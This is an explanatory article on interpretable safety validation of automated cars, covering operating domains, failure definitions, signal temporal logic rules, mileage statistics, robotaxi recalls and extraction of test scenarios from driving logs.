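# Interpretable safety validation of autonomous systems: extracting scenarios, generating adversarial tests and explaining failures

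## What interpretable safety validation is

Interpretable safety validation is testing that finds an autonomous system's failures and describes the conditions that cause them in a form people can read and check. The system is usually an automated car. Engineers run its driving software in simulation, vary what other road users and the sensors do until the car fails, and then try to state in words or a short formula when it fails. Researchers developed most of the methods for driving and now apply parts of them to robots, aircraft and software agents built on language models.

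The word "interpretable" belongs to the account of the failure. The driving software itself may remain a neural network whose workings nobody can follow.

### The parts of a validation problem

The system under test is the thing whose safety is in question, for instance the planner that decides when a car brakes and turns. Disturbances are whatever can vary in its surroundings and affect it: another driver's acceleration, rain, an error in a distance measurement. A simulator brings the two together. At each time step it takes the current state of the road, *s*, the system's action, *a*, and the disturbance, *x*, and computes the next state:

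*s*(t+1) = *f*( *s*(t), *a*(t), *x*(t) )

A run lasts ten or twenty simulated seconds. A failure test then checks the record of the run for a failure, which in the simplest case is a collision. Engineers choose only the starting state and the disturbances, so validation becomes a search for values of these that lead to failure. The search space is large. Even a ten-second run with a single disturbance, updated every tenth of a second, requires choosing a hundred numbers.

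Failure has a wider meaning here than in older vehicle engineering, where it meant that a faulty part had stopped working. An automated car can crash with every part in order, because its designers did not foresee a situation or because a learned component performs badly in it. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) trace how this happens. Glare hides the vehicle ahead from the camera, the car does not brake, and people are hurt if the gap is short. This sequence can be interrupted at any step. Tracking software will usually fill in one missed camera frame, and a missed vehicle matters less when it is far away. A failure therefore tends to require several circumstances at once, and a useful description has to name the combination.

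A made-up example of a left turn shows what such a description adds. An automated car waits to turn across oncoming traffic and needs 4.5 seconds to clear the oncoming lane. Its planner assumes that approaching vehicles will hold their speed, and it turns if the nearest one is at least 5.5 seconds away. In one simulated run, the nearest vehicle is 80 metres away and travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h). The planner calculates that it will arrive in 5.7 seconds, so the car turns. The other driver accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, covers the distance in 4.4 seconds and hits the car.

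That single failing run, a list of exact values that ends in a collision, proves that the system can fail. Engineers need more runs to find out whether a distance of 78 metres would have been any better, or whether the colour of the other car mattered. If the other driver accelerates at only 1 metre per second squared, the vehicle takes 4.9 seconds to arrive and the car gets clear. At 2 metres per second squared, every starting distance from 77 metres (the shortest the planner accepts at that speed) to 83 metres ends in a collision, whatever the other car's colour. Engineers can now write down a failure condition: with traffic approaching at 14 metres per second, the car fails if it starts its turn when the nearest vehicle is 77 to 83 metres away and that vehicle accelerates at 2 metres per second squared or more. More loosely, the car fails when it takes a gap that is only just long enough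 and the other driver speeds up.

Unlike the single run, the condition predicts which other values lead to collisions, so tests can show it is wrong. Engineers can sample new values inside the range and check whether collisions occur, then sample values outside it and check whether collisions stop. They can also look up how often human drivers accelerate towards a turning car. When they change the planner, they can retest the whole range, not only the first case found.

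Vehicle recalls contain real examples of the same step. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), replaces this event with a general condition in which, on higher-speed roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross.

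The defect behind a second recall was harder to state in one sentence. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed 13 events from April and May. Six were in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, and seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars passed between cones into lanes under construction. The report says that "under certain circumstances" the car may enter such a zone and drive at speed, because it gives too much weight to avoiding other hazards, fails to recognise the zone, or both. This description is easy to understand, but it doesn't specify the circumstances, and it combines two mechanisms that probably need different repairs. In November, after Waymo had made corrections, three of its cars entered another closure near Burlingame. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua,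 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited this and an incident with Highway Patrol cars when it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. A more precise condition might not have prevented the Burlingame incident, but it would have given engineers something definite to test the repair against.

### Why driven distance is weak evidence

The obvious alternative is to drive the cars on real roads and record what happens. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive.

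Suppose a car has the same small probability *F* of a fatal failure in every mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *F*, a tester needs that chance to be down to 5%:

(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F*

If a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on its fatal crash rate is about 3/*n*. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Bounding a fleet's rate at that level would take about 275 million miles without a fatal crash, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. A single fatal crash along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

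Other questions cost more. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a tester must observe about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock set out the distances for three human benchmarks:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
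| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this estimate, and similar ones from Volvo and the driver-assistance company Mobileye, for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial formula above. It applies only weakly to the larger figures, because Kalra and Paddock use the normal approximation only where they expect more than 30 events.

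Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, up from 220 million in March (Waymo, 2026), and at that pace it has probably passed 275 million by now. This is more than enough to measure common events. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. An independent study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. But Waymo states that it still has too few miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths alone, and it does not report them separately.

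More miles will settle that in time, but they will not remove two other weaknesses. The calculation assumes one fixed rate *F*, while the software keeps changing. Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab told Sataua that the car on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Waymo pools miles across releases because splitting them by release would leave too few in each group. To approve each new release, it relies on a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

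The other weakness is that a crash rate contains no information about circumstances. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, because its freeway mileage is still small, so the 82% doesn't apply to freeway construction zones. A freeway crash count would not have revealed the problem in November either, because those incidents, according to the company, caused no collisions or injuries. The regulator still called the freeway service an "imminent hazard".

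### From miles to scenarios

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need simulation, scenario tests and other methods alongside road driving. By 2021, Zhang and colleagues considered it clear that validation by mileage was infeasible for automated driving, and that driven miles and disengagement reports (records of when the automation hands over or a safety driver takes over) were far from sufficient for reasoning about risk. Most miles are uneventful, but testers who can choose what happens don't have to wait for an eventful one.

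The scenario became the preferred unit of safety validation. It is a sequence of situations over time, including the road, the actors and what they do. Engineers describe scenarios at several levels of detail, from a sentence to a full set of exact values. The number of possible scenarios is practically infinite, so developers first restrict the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and then search it for scenarios that carry a risk of harm. Zhang and colleagues found 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 on finding such scenarios.

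A drawback of testing with chosen scenarios is that, unlike miles driven in ordinary service, they are not a sample of ordinary driving. If a car fails in 30 of 100 chosen scenarios, nobody can convert this into a failure rate per mile without knowing how often each scenario occurs. The simulator must also be faithful enough for the result to mean anything.

The percentage of scenarios a system passes, like its crash rate, can leave its failures unexplained. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are good evidence of the software's ability, but an engineer would next want to know what the remaining 18% have in common.

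### The 2024 definition and a wider one

The name for work on that question comes from research on explainable AI, which tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 84 publications and sorted the methods into five categories.

- Interpretable design: the driving software is simple enough in structure for people to follow.
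- Interpretable surrogate models: a readable model imitates an opaque one.
- Interpretable monitoring: a readable model checks the opaque one's outputs while the car drives.
- Auxiliary explanations: the software produces extra information as it computes, such as a heat map of the image regions that influenced a decision.
- Interpretable safety validation: the readable part is in the test, and the work takes place before deployment.

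SafeX, the framework that the same researchers propose for combining such methods in a car, draws on every category except validation.

The review defines interpretable safety validation as testing an automated vehicle with a readable algorithm that generates "adversarial behaviours" for other road users, meaning behaviours chosen to make the car fail. Its summary also includes methods that extract accident scenarios for later tests. The review places only five works in this category. According to its descriptions, just two generate behaviour for other road users, and one extracts accident scenarios. The other two produce visual explanations or readable intermediate features for the driving software, so they fit neither the definition nor the summary well.

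Kuznietsov and colleagues regret that this category has received less attention than the others, because dangerous driving situations are rare and varied, and testing for them is among the hardest problems in the field. Part of the gap is probably due to their search terms. Their September 2023 search required words such as "explain" or "interpret" in the title, keywords or abstract, and many papers on finding critical scenarios would not contain them. Still, many researchers work on finding failures, and far fewer also study whether a person can understand the results.

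This report uses "interpretable safety validation" in its wider sense, to mean any testing that finds failures and describes in readable terms the conditions under which they occur. The disturbance may be a driver, a sensor error or the weather, and the system under test may be a car or something else. The term includes extracting scenarios and explaining failures after a search has found them, but not monitoring a car in service.

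### Readable by design and explained afterwards

How much to trust a readable description of a failure depends on how it was produced. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system interpretable if a reasonably experienced user can understand both its output and the process that produced it. They call a system explainable if it provides an explanation along with its usual output, though that explanation may not match what happened inside the system.

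In testing, readable by design means that the search works with readable descriptions from the start. The review describes work in which Anthony Corso and Mykel Kochenderfer generated likely failures of automated vehicles from expressions in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about values that change over time. For the left turn, such an expression might be "the oncoming vehicle accelerates at 2 metres per second squared or more until the car has left the lane". The expression produces the test, so there is no hidden process that it could describe wrongly, but it can still be too broad or too narrow. The search also cannot find a failure that the chosen vocabulary cannot express, so people who know the domain well should choose the vocabulary.

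The alternative is to search for failures first and explain them later. Adaptive stress testing, for example, usually trains a reinforcement-learning agent to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. The result is a long series of numbers, which a second method then has to summarise. The search can find any failure the simulator allows, but the summary may be plausible and false. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that heat maps and attention weights (the scores by which a network weighs parts of its input) can look convincing without reflecting how the software reached its decision. For instance, a heat map of the left turn might highlight the oncoming car's headlamps, leading an engineer to suspect glare and spend a week checking the camera when the fault was in the planner's assumption about speed.

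Unlike a passenger or a court, testers can switch the headlamps off in the simulator and run the turn again. If the collision still happens, glare was not needed for it. An explanation made after a failure is best treated as a hypothesis until someone has tested it this way. A condition that was readable from the start needs the same check on its limits.

Engineers first define the operating conditions and what counts as a failure, then extract scenarios from recordings and crash reports. They search these scenarios for adversarial tests and readable failure conditions, and check that each simulated failure would also count as a failure on a real road. They then explain the failures that remain, build new tests from the explanations, and check whether people can use the explanations. Finally, they assemble a traceable record of what the tests covered.

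## Defining the operating conditions and what counts as failure

Suppose an automated car is driving on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a car doing 20 metres per second cuts in 15 metres ahead. The automated car brakes hard and comes within 1.7 metres of the other car without touching it. Engineers can't say whether this was a failure, or even a fair test, until they have decided which conditions the system must handle and what counts as failure.

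### The operational design domain

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines the operational design domain (ODD) to include limits on environment, place and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets operating conditions for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. These systems may operate only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original text capped their speed at 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h. A cut-in at 108 km/h was therefore outside every system's operating domain under the original text, but today it may be inside, in which case a crash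 would count against the system.

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft global regulation would require manufacturers to describe the operating domain in more detail, covering geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

An autonomous car has to recognise when conditions fall outside its operating domain. Even if Waymo had excluded flooded roads from its domain, the robotaxi that drove into floodwater in April 2026 would still have had to recognise the flood and stop. Tests therefore have to cover conditions at the edge of the domain as well as those inside it.

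### Scenarios at three levels of detail

Engineers describe events within the domain as scenarios. *Road vehicles* (2022), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a scene as a snapshot of everything of interest at one moment and how those things relate. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, usually including the automated car and its interactions as it drives. A test scenario is intended for testing and assessment and may include its own success criteria.

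The term "failure scenario" can confuse testers because the European Commission regulation uses it only for scenarios in which a component of the vehicle or its driving system fails. If every component works and the vehicle still hits a car that cut in, the event better fits the regulation's category of "critical scenarios".

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of detail because the stages of development make incompatible demands. Experts discussing hazards need ordinary language, while engineers writing technical requirements need ranges of values in a formal notation. A simulator needs exact numbers, or nobody can repeat the run. The cut-in looks like this at each level:

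- Functional: on a straight motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the automated car's lane.
- Logical: the automated car travels at 25 to 35 metres per second, and the other car is 5 to 20 metres per second slower and enters 5 to 100 metres ahead.
- Concrete: the speeds are 30 and 20 metres per second, and the gap is 15 metres.

A logical scenario can also include the probability of each value and conditions that link the values, such as a rule that wider lanes go with gentler curves. Only a concrete scenario can be run, and Menzel and colleagues add that it becomes a test case only once someone specifies how the system should behave.

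Some researchers have criticized the scheme. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates two meanings of "concrete": exact values for a few attributes, as in the list above, and a full trajectory for every vehicle. The difference matters when a second laboratory repeats a test, because two simulators can start with the same speeds and gap but move the other car into the lane along different paths. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) describes a fourth, "abstract" level that Neurohr and colleagues added between functional and logical. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which reviews work up to October 2025, found that the original three levels were still the most common categories.

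### Six layers for describing the surroundings

The three levels don't specify what a scenario should contain, so many testers use a checklist of six layers from PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway automation. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) refined the layers and extended them to cities.

| Layer | Typical contents | In the cut-in |
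|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, signs | Two straight lanes with a broken line between them |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails | A guardrail |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks, covered markings | Cones that narrow the lane |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals | Both cars, their speeds and the gap |
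| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy road | Rain, which lengthens braking |
| 6. Digital information | Traffic-light states, radio messages | A message that the other car is about to change lanes |

One object can move between layers. A standing tree belongs in layer 2, a falling tree in layer 4, and a tree that lies across the road for the whole scenario in layer 3. The layers contain only what an outside observer could record. They include fog, in layer 5, but not whether the fog hides another car from a particular camera. That depends on the camera's position, so engineers have to work it out from the rest of the description.

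Comparing studies requires knowing which version of the model each one uses. Earlier versions put traffic signs in layer 2, but Scholtes and colleagues moved them to layer 1. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) sorted 32 studies by an older five-layer version. Most of the studies varied the moving objects, and more than half did not vary weather or lighting. If a study never varies rain, the failure conditions it finds can't include rain, even if rain matters on the road.

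### Too many combinations

A fairly simple model of a cut-in has eight parameters: the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, how fast the other car moves sideways, how hard it then brakes, the curve of the road, the wetness of the surface and the visibility. With 20 values each, they make 20⁸ concrete scenarios, or 25.6 billion. At one run per second, one simulator would need about 811 years to run them all. A thousand simulators would need almost ten months to cover this one logical scenario for one software release.

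A grid of twenty gaps from 5 to 100 metres tests one every 5 metres, so it would still miss a fault that appears only between 16 and 19 metres. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites work by Mori and colleagues in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than the ones it included.

For the cut-in, simple mechanics can replace much of the grid. Let *v* be the closing speed (the difference between the two cars' speeds), *t* the system's reaction time and *a* its braking. While the system reacts, the gap shrinks by *vt*. While it brakes down to the other car's speed, the gap shrinks by a further *v*²/(2*a*). If the other car holds its speed, the automated car avoids it only when

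gap > *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the system needs a gap of 13.3 metres at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, and 26.3 metres at 15. Reversing the inequality gives a readable failure condition: the car hits a vehicle that cuts in closer than this distance. The condition covers every combination of gap and closing speed, and testers can check it with a few runs on either side of the boundary. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car should hit a vehicle that cuts in 13 metres ahead and miss one that cuts in 14 metres ahead.

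A result that contradicts the formula is also useful. Suppose the car collides from 18 metres at the same closing speed, although it brakes at the full 6 metres per second squared. It may have taken nearly a second to react, in which case engineers can look for the delay in the software that detects other vehicles. Or the other driver may not have held a steady speed. If that driver starts braking at 2 metres per second squared on entering the lane, the automated car needs 20.4 metres, and the failure condition has to include that braking.

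### Choosing a failure test

Regulations leave engineers to decide much of what counts as failure. United Nations Regulation 157 forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The draft global regulation forbids driving behaviour that causes a collision, but Sidley notes that it sets no quantitative performance requirements. UN News (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted rules in June 2026 requiring automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that a draft regulation on approving such vehicles will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. Somebody must turn all these requirements into measurements before a computer can check the record of a run against them.

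Collision is the easiest failure to measure because the simulator can detect when two outlines touch. Most studies reviewed by Zhong and colleagues looked for safety-critical events, and a few counted driving in the wrong lane or not completing the task as failures.

Time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed, also identifies some near misses. Under the European Commission regulation, for two cars in the same lane, it is the distance between them divided by their closing speed. When paths cross, it is the automated car's distance from the other vehicle's line of travel divided by the automated car's own speed. The cut-in at 15 metres starts with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

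No single threshold for this measure works at every closing speed, though testers often want one. In the braking formula, the required gap divided by the closing speed is *t* + *v*/(2*a*), which is 1.33 seconds at 10 metres per second and 1.75 seconds at 15. If testers flag every cut-in that starts below 1.5 seconds, they will flag one at 14 metres and 10 metres per second, which the car can handle, and pass one at 24 metres and 15 metres per second, which ends in a crash. The measure also misses the danger of following too closely at equal speeds. A car travelling 3 metres behind another at the same 108 km/h has no finite time to collision, but it would hit the car in front almost at once if that car braked.

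United Nations Regulation 157 instead uses the braking required. It defines a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot prevent the collision. After a reaction time of half a second, the cut-in at 15 metres requires braking at exactly 5 metres per second squared, so the risk just counts as imminent.

Traffic law is harder to turn into a test, because good drivers sometimes break it, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid a crash. A car can also end up following too closely because another driver cuts in. The draft European rules quoted in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) allow an automated car to be too close temporarily in this case, but require it to then readjust its distance.

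A car can score well on all these tests by doing nothing. If it stops at a junction and never sets off, it hits nobody and may break few rules, but it blocks the traffic behind it. Testers therefore also require the car to make progress, for instance by moving off within 60 seconds when its way is clear.

### Writing the rules in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) can express such rules precisely enough for a computer to check. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) describe its parts in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*. A comparison such as "gap > 2" turns a series of measurements into a series of true and false values, which "and", "or" and "not" can combine. The operator "always" (□) requires a statement to be true throughout a time interval, and "eventually" (◇) requires it to be true at least once in that interval.

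- □[0,3] (gap > 2): for the first 3 seconds, the gap always stays above 2 metres.
- ◇[0,10] (gap > 40): at some moment in the first 10 seconds, the gap exceeds 40 metres.

The choice of operator can determine whether the car passes or fails. If a rule used "always" to require a 40-metre gap, the car would fail as soon as another vehicle cut in closer than that. Using "eventually" instead gives the car ten seconds to restore the gap, which better matches the intent of the draft European rules.

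In Corso and Kochenderfer's search for likely failures, a formula is either true or false. Other testers also compute a robustness score, which measures how far a run is from breaking a rule. For "gap > 2", the score at each moment is the gap minus 2. "Always" takes the lowest score in its interval and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. A positive score for the whole formula means the run satisfied the rule, and a negative score means it broke the rule.

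The following distances come from the cut-in at 15 metres, with the automated car keeping its brakes on throughout.

| Seconds after the cut-in | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (metres) | 15 | 10 | 5.75 | 3 | 1.75 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Gap minus 2 | 13 | 8 | 3.75 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 1.75 |

The run breaks the rule that the gap must always exceed 2 metres, because the lowest value in the bottom row is −0.25, a shortfall of 25 centimetres. The same run passes a pure collision rule, □[0,3] (gap > 0), with a score of 1.75. The "eventually" rule ◇[2,3] (gap > 3) covers the last three measurements, which score −1.25, −1 and 0.75. The run satisfies this rule because the highest score is positive.

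The score lets engineers rank runs that all pass. A cut-in at 30 metres would also avoid a collision, but with more than 16 metres to spare, and a search program can use the difference to move towards failure. However, coarse sampling makes the car look slightly safer than it was, because the smallest gap in this run, 1.67 metres, occurred between two measurements. When a rule combines distance and speed, "and" compares metres with metres per second, so the result depends on the units unless testers rescale them. A score of −0.25 also means something different at motorway speed than in a car park. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether engineers read such formulas correctly.

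### How a poor definition misleads

If every collision counts as a failure, the number of failures depends mostly on which tests are run. For example, a test set might contain 40 cut-ins, covering 20 gaps from 5 to 100 metres at closing speeds of 10 and 15 metres per second. By the braking formula, a car that reacts in half a second crashes in 7 of them, and a car that takes a full second crashes in the same 7 and two more. Faster software could prevent few of the 7 shared crashes. Only the other two, at gaps of 15 and 30 metres, show the effect of the slower car's extra delay. A search that rewards any collision may never reach those two, because a cut-in at 5 metres always causes one.

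Counting only collisions as failures, by contrast, passes near misses such as the cut-in at 15 metres, in which the gap shrank to 1.67 metres. On a wetter road that limited braking to 5 metres per second squared, the gap would have closed completely. A team that tested on a dry road and recorded only crashes would have no reason to repeat the test on a wet one.

Testers can discard collisions that no careful driver could have prevented, but which collisions qualify depends on where the record begins. If it begins when another vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead, at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the collision seems unpreventable because the automated car needs 13.3 metres to avoid it. However, United Nations Regulation 157 also requires anticipation, including of vehicles that cut in. If the car notices the other vehicle drifting towards the line and slows at 2 metres per second squared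 for one second before the cut-in, the closing speed falls to 8 metres per second and the gap at the cut-in is 11 metres instead of 10. The car then needs only 9.3 metres, so it avoids the crash.

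## Extracting scenarios from recordings and crash reports

A logical scenario for a cut-in needs a range of gaps, which engineers base on evidence from driving logs, crash reports and video. A guessed range, such as 5 to 100 metres, may include cut-ins that no driver makes, and it doesn't show how often the dangerous ones happen.

### Driving logs

A driving log contains a track for each vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian near the recording car, with its position, speed and heading several times a second. Perception software computes the tracks from camera, radar and laser data, so the log also contains the software's mistakes. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) cites an example in which engineers selected rare events, such as evading an out-of-control motorcycle, from 6.4 million miles of driving. These events made up 0.03% of the data.

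The first step is to clean the tracks. Guo, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset*, used Waymo's published recordings. They filled gaps in each track by interpolating between the measurements on either side, then smoothed the speeds, assuming that any abrupt change was a measurement error. That assumption is usually right, but a real emergency stop is also abrupt, so heavy smoothing can flatten the events a safety tester most wants to keep.

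Rules then attach tags such as "braking" or "changing lane" to stretches of each track. De Gelder, Manders and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, avoided a plain acceleration threshold because sensor noise would trigger it. Their rule compares a vehicle's speed with its lowest and highest speed over the previous second, and ignores speed changes of less than 1 metre per second. They tag another vehicle as changing lane when its position switches from one side of a lane line to the other. For city driving, Guo and colleagues found that a threshold on turning rate alone would miss very quick and very slow turns, so they also require the heading to change by more than 45 degrees in total. They tag two road users as being on a collision course if their outlines would overlap within five seconds at their current speeds and turning rates.

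A scenario is then a sequence of tags. In a cut-in, another car is changing lane and immediately afterwards, still changing lane, becomes the nearest vehicle ahead, while the recording car stays in its lane on a motorway. A program searches for this sequence, and the times of the match mark where to cut out the segment. Anyone can read and dispute the definition, and the same tags can define other scenarios.

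De Gelder and colleagues tried this on four hours of driving by a car with three radars and a camera. The program found 33 of 36 cut-ins and reported three that had not happened. All three false detections came from errors in the measured lane lines, which made it look as if a car had changed lanes. The program missed cut-ins when another vehicle blocked the view or when the car cutting in emerged from a blind spot beside the recording car. A car that comes out of a blind spot probably cuts in close, so the missed cut-ins may be among the most dangerous.

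At a larger scale, Guo and colleagues extracted 215,090 scenarios of three kinds: left turns across an oncoming car, close passes of cyclists, and pedestrians crossing in front of a vehicle. They checked a random 116 and found no errors. By the same rule as for failure-free miles, this bounds the share of wrong extractions at about 3/116, or 2.6%, which could still be some 5,600 scenarios. Checking extracted scenarios can't show which ones the program missed, so they also ran it on 30 simulated recordings where they knew the right answer. It found every scenario, though simulated tracks are probably cleaner than real ones.

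### From a trajectory table to a logical scenario

The following invented log shows a cut-in. The recording car drives at a steady 30 metres per second. The last column gives the other car's distance from the line between the lanes, which is negative while that car is still in the next lane.

| Time (s) | Other car's speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Distance from line (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 40 | −1.7 |
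| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 | −1.7 |
| 1.0 | 25 | 35 | −1.1 |
| 1.5 | missing | missing | missing |
| 2.0 | 25 | 30 | 0.1 |
| 2.5 | 31 | 27.5 | 0.7 |
| 3.0 | 25 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 3.5 | 25 | 22.5 | 1.7 |
| 4.0 | 25 | 20 | 1.7 |

Interpolation fills the missing row with a speed of 25, a gap of 32.5 metres and a distance of −0.5 metres. The speed of 31 at 2.5 seconds must be wrong, because the car would have had to accelerate and then brake at 12 metres per second squared, more than ordinary cars can manage. The gap also kept shrinking by 2.5 metres every half second, which fits a speed of 25. A rule that doesn't check for such errors would tag this one as hard braking just after the cut-in, and engineers would then test the system against a manoeuvre that never happened.

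In the cleaned table, the other car moves sideways from 0.5 to 3.5 seconds and crosses the line just before 2.0 seconds. The segment starts and ends with this sideways movement, but engineers should also keep a few seconds before it so that the tested system has the same chance as a human driver to notice the drift. Three parameters describe the segment: a closing speed of 5 metres per second, a gap of 30 metres when the car enters the lane, and a sideways speed of 1.1 metres per second (3.4 metres in 3 seconds).

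Suppose that the same rules find six cut-ins in 20 hours of driving. Their closing speeds and gaps are 2 metres per second at 12 metres, 4 at 22, 5 at 30, 6 at 38, 8 at 45 and 10 at 60. The lowest and highest values give a logical scenario:

- automated car's speed: 28 to 33 metres per second
- closing speed: 2 to 10 metres per second
- gap on entering the lane: 12 to 60 metres
- sideways speed: 0.8 to 1.4 metres per second

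None of the six cut-ins was dangerous. At the highest closing speed, the braking formula gives a stopping requirement of 13.3 metres for a car that reacts in half a second, and the actual gap was 60 metres. But the ranges allow a gap of 12 metres at that closing speed, which ends in a crash. The log contains no such case because the drivers who cut in close were travelling at nearly the same speed as the recording car. Engineers can add a condition that links gap to closing speed, or keep the unrecorded combination and label it as an extrapolation. Otherwise they may later present this crash as a failure in recorded traffic.

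### Estimating how often a scenario occurs

Six cut-ins in 20 hours is a rate of 0.3 per hour, but with so few events the 95% interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.65. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes storing such a rate with each scenario in a test database, along with the probability of each concrete version, so that testers can weight their results.

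The rate can also determine how wide a range should be. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, use it to put a number on "reasonably foreseeable", the term in United Nations Regulation 157. They choose the range so that

scenarios per hour × share of scenarios outside the range = accepted rate per hour

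If the accepted rate is one per 10,000 hours and cut-ins occur 0.3 times an hour, only one cut-in in 3,000 may fall outside the range. Six recordings are too few to locate that limit. Engineers therefore fit a probability distribution to the recorded values and read the limit from its tail. A common method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on each recorded event and adds the curves together. The fitted distribution then extends beyond the most extreme event by an amount that depends on the width of the curves.

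The method used to fit a distribution to scenario parameters can greatly change the estimated collision risk. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) extracted 2,916 cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways and described each by four parameters. They fitted one distribution with kernel density estimation and another with a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution to match the data. They then simulated the same driver model on cut-ins drawn from each. The collision probability was about 40 times as high with kernel density estimation as with the normalizing flow.

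Nobody knows which estimate is nearer the truth. The neural network predicted unseen cut-ins better overall than the older method, but did no better at the extreme values that led to collisions. More recordings help, and both estimates fell as the researchers added data. Still, a rate of common cut-ins estimated from a few hundred hours of logs is far more reliable than a probability of fatal ones estimated from the same logs.

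### Finding scenarios with plain-language queries

Tag rules find only what someone has already defined. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to let testers search for a scenario by describing it in ordinary words. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a replacement for database queries that took a lot of manual effort to write.

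*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) is the main public test of such systems, with 10,000 queries over 1,000 logs of 15 to 20 seconds each. For a query such as "vehicle making left turn through ego-vehicle's path while it is raining" (the ego vehicle is the recording car), a system must decide whether the event occurs in a log, when it starts and ends, and which road users take part. The queried event doesn't occur in 2,000 of the query-log pairs.

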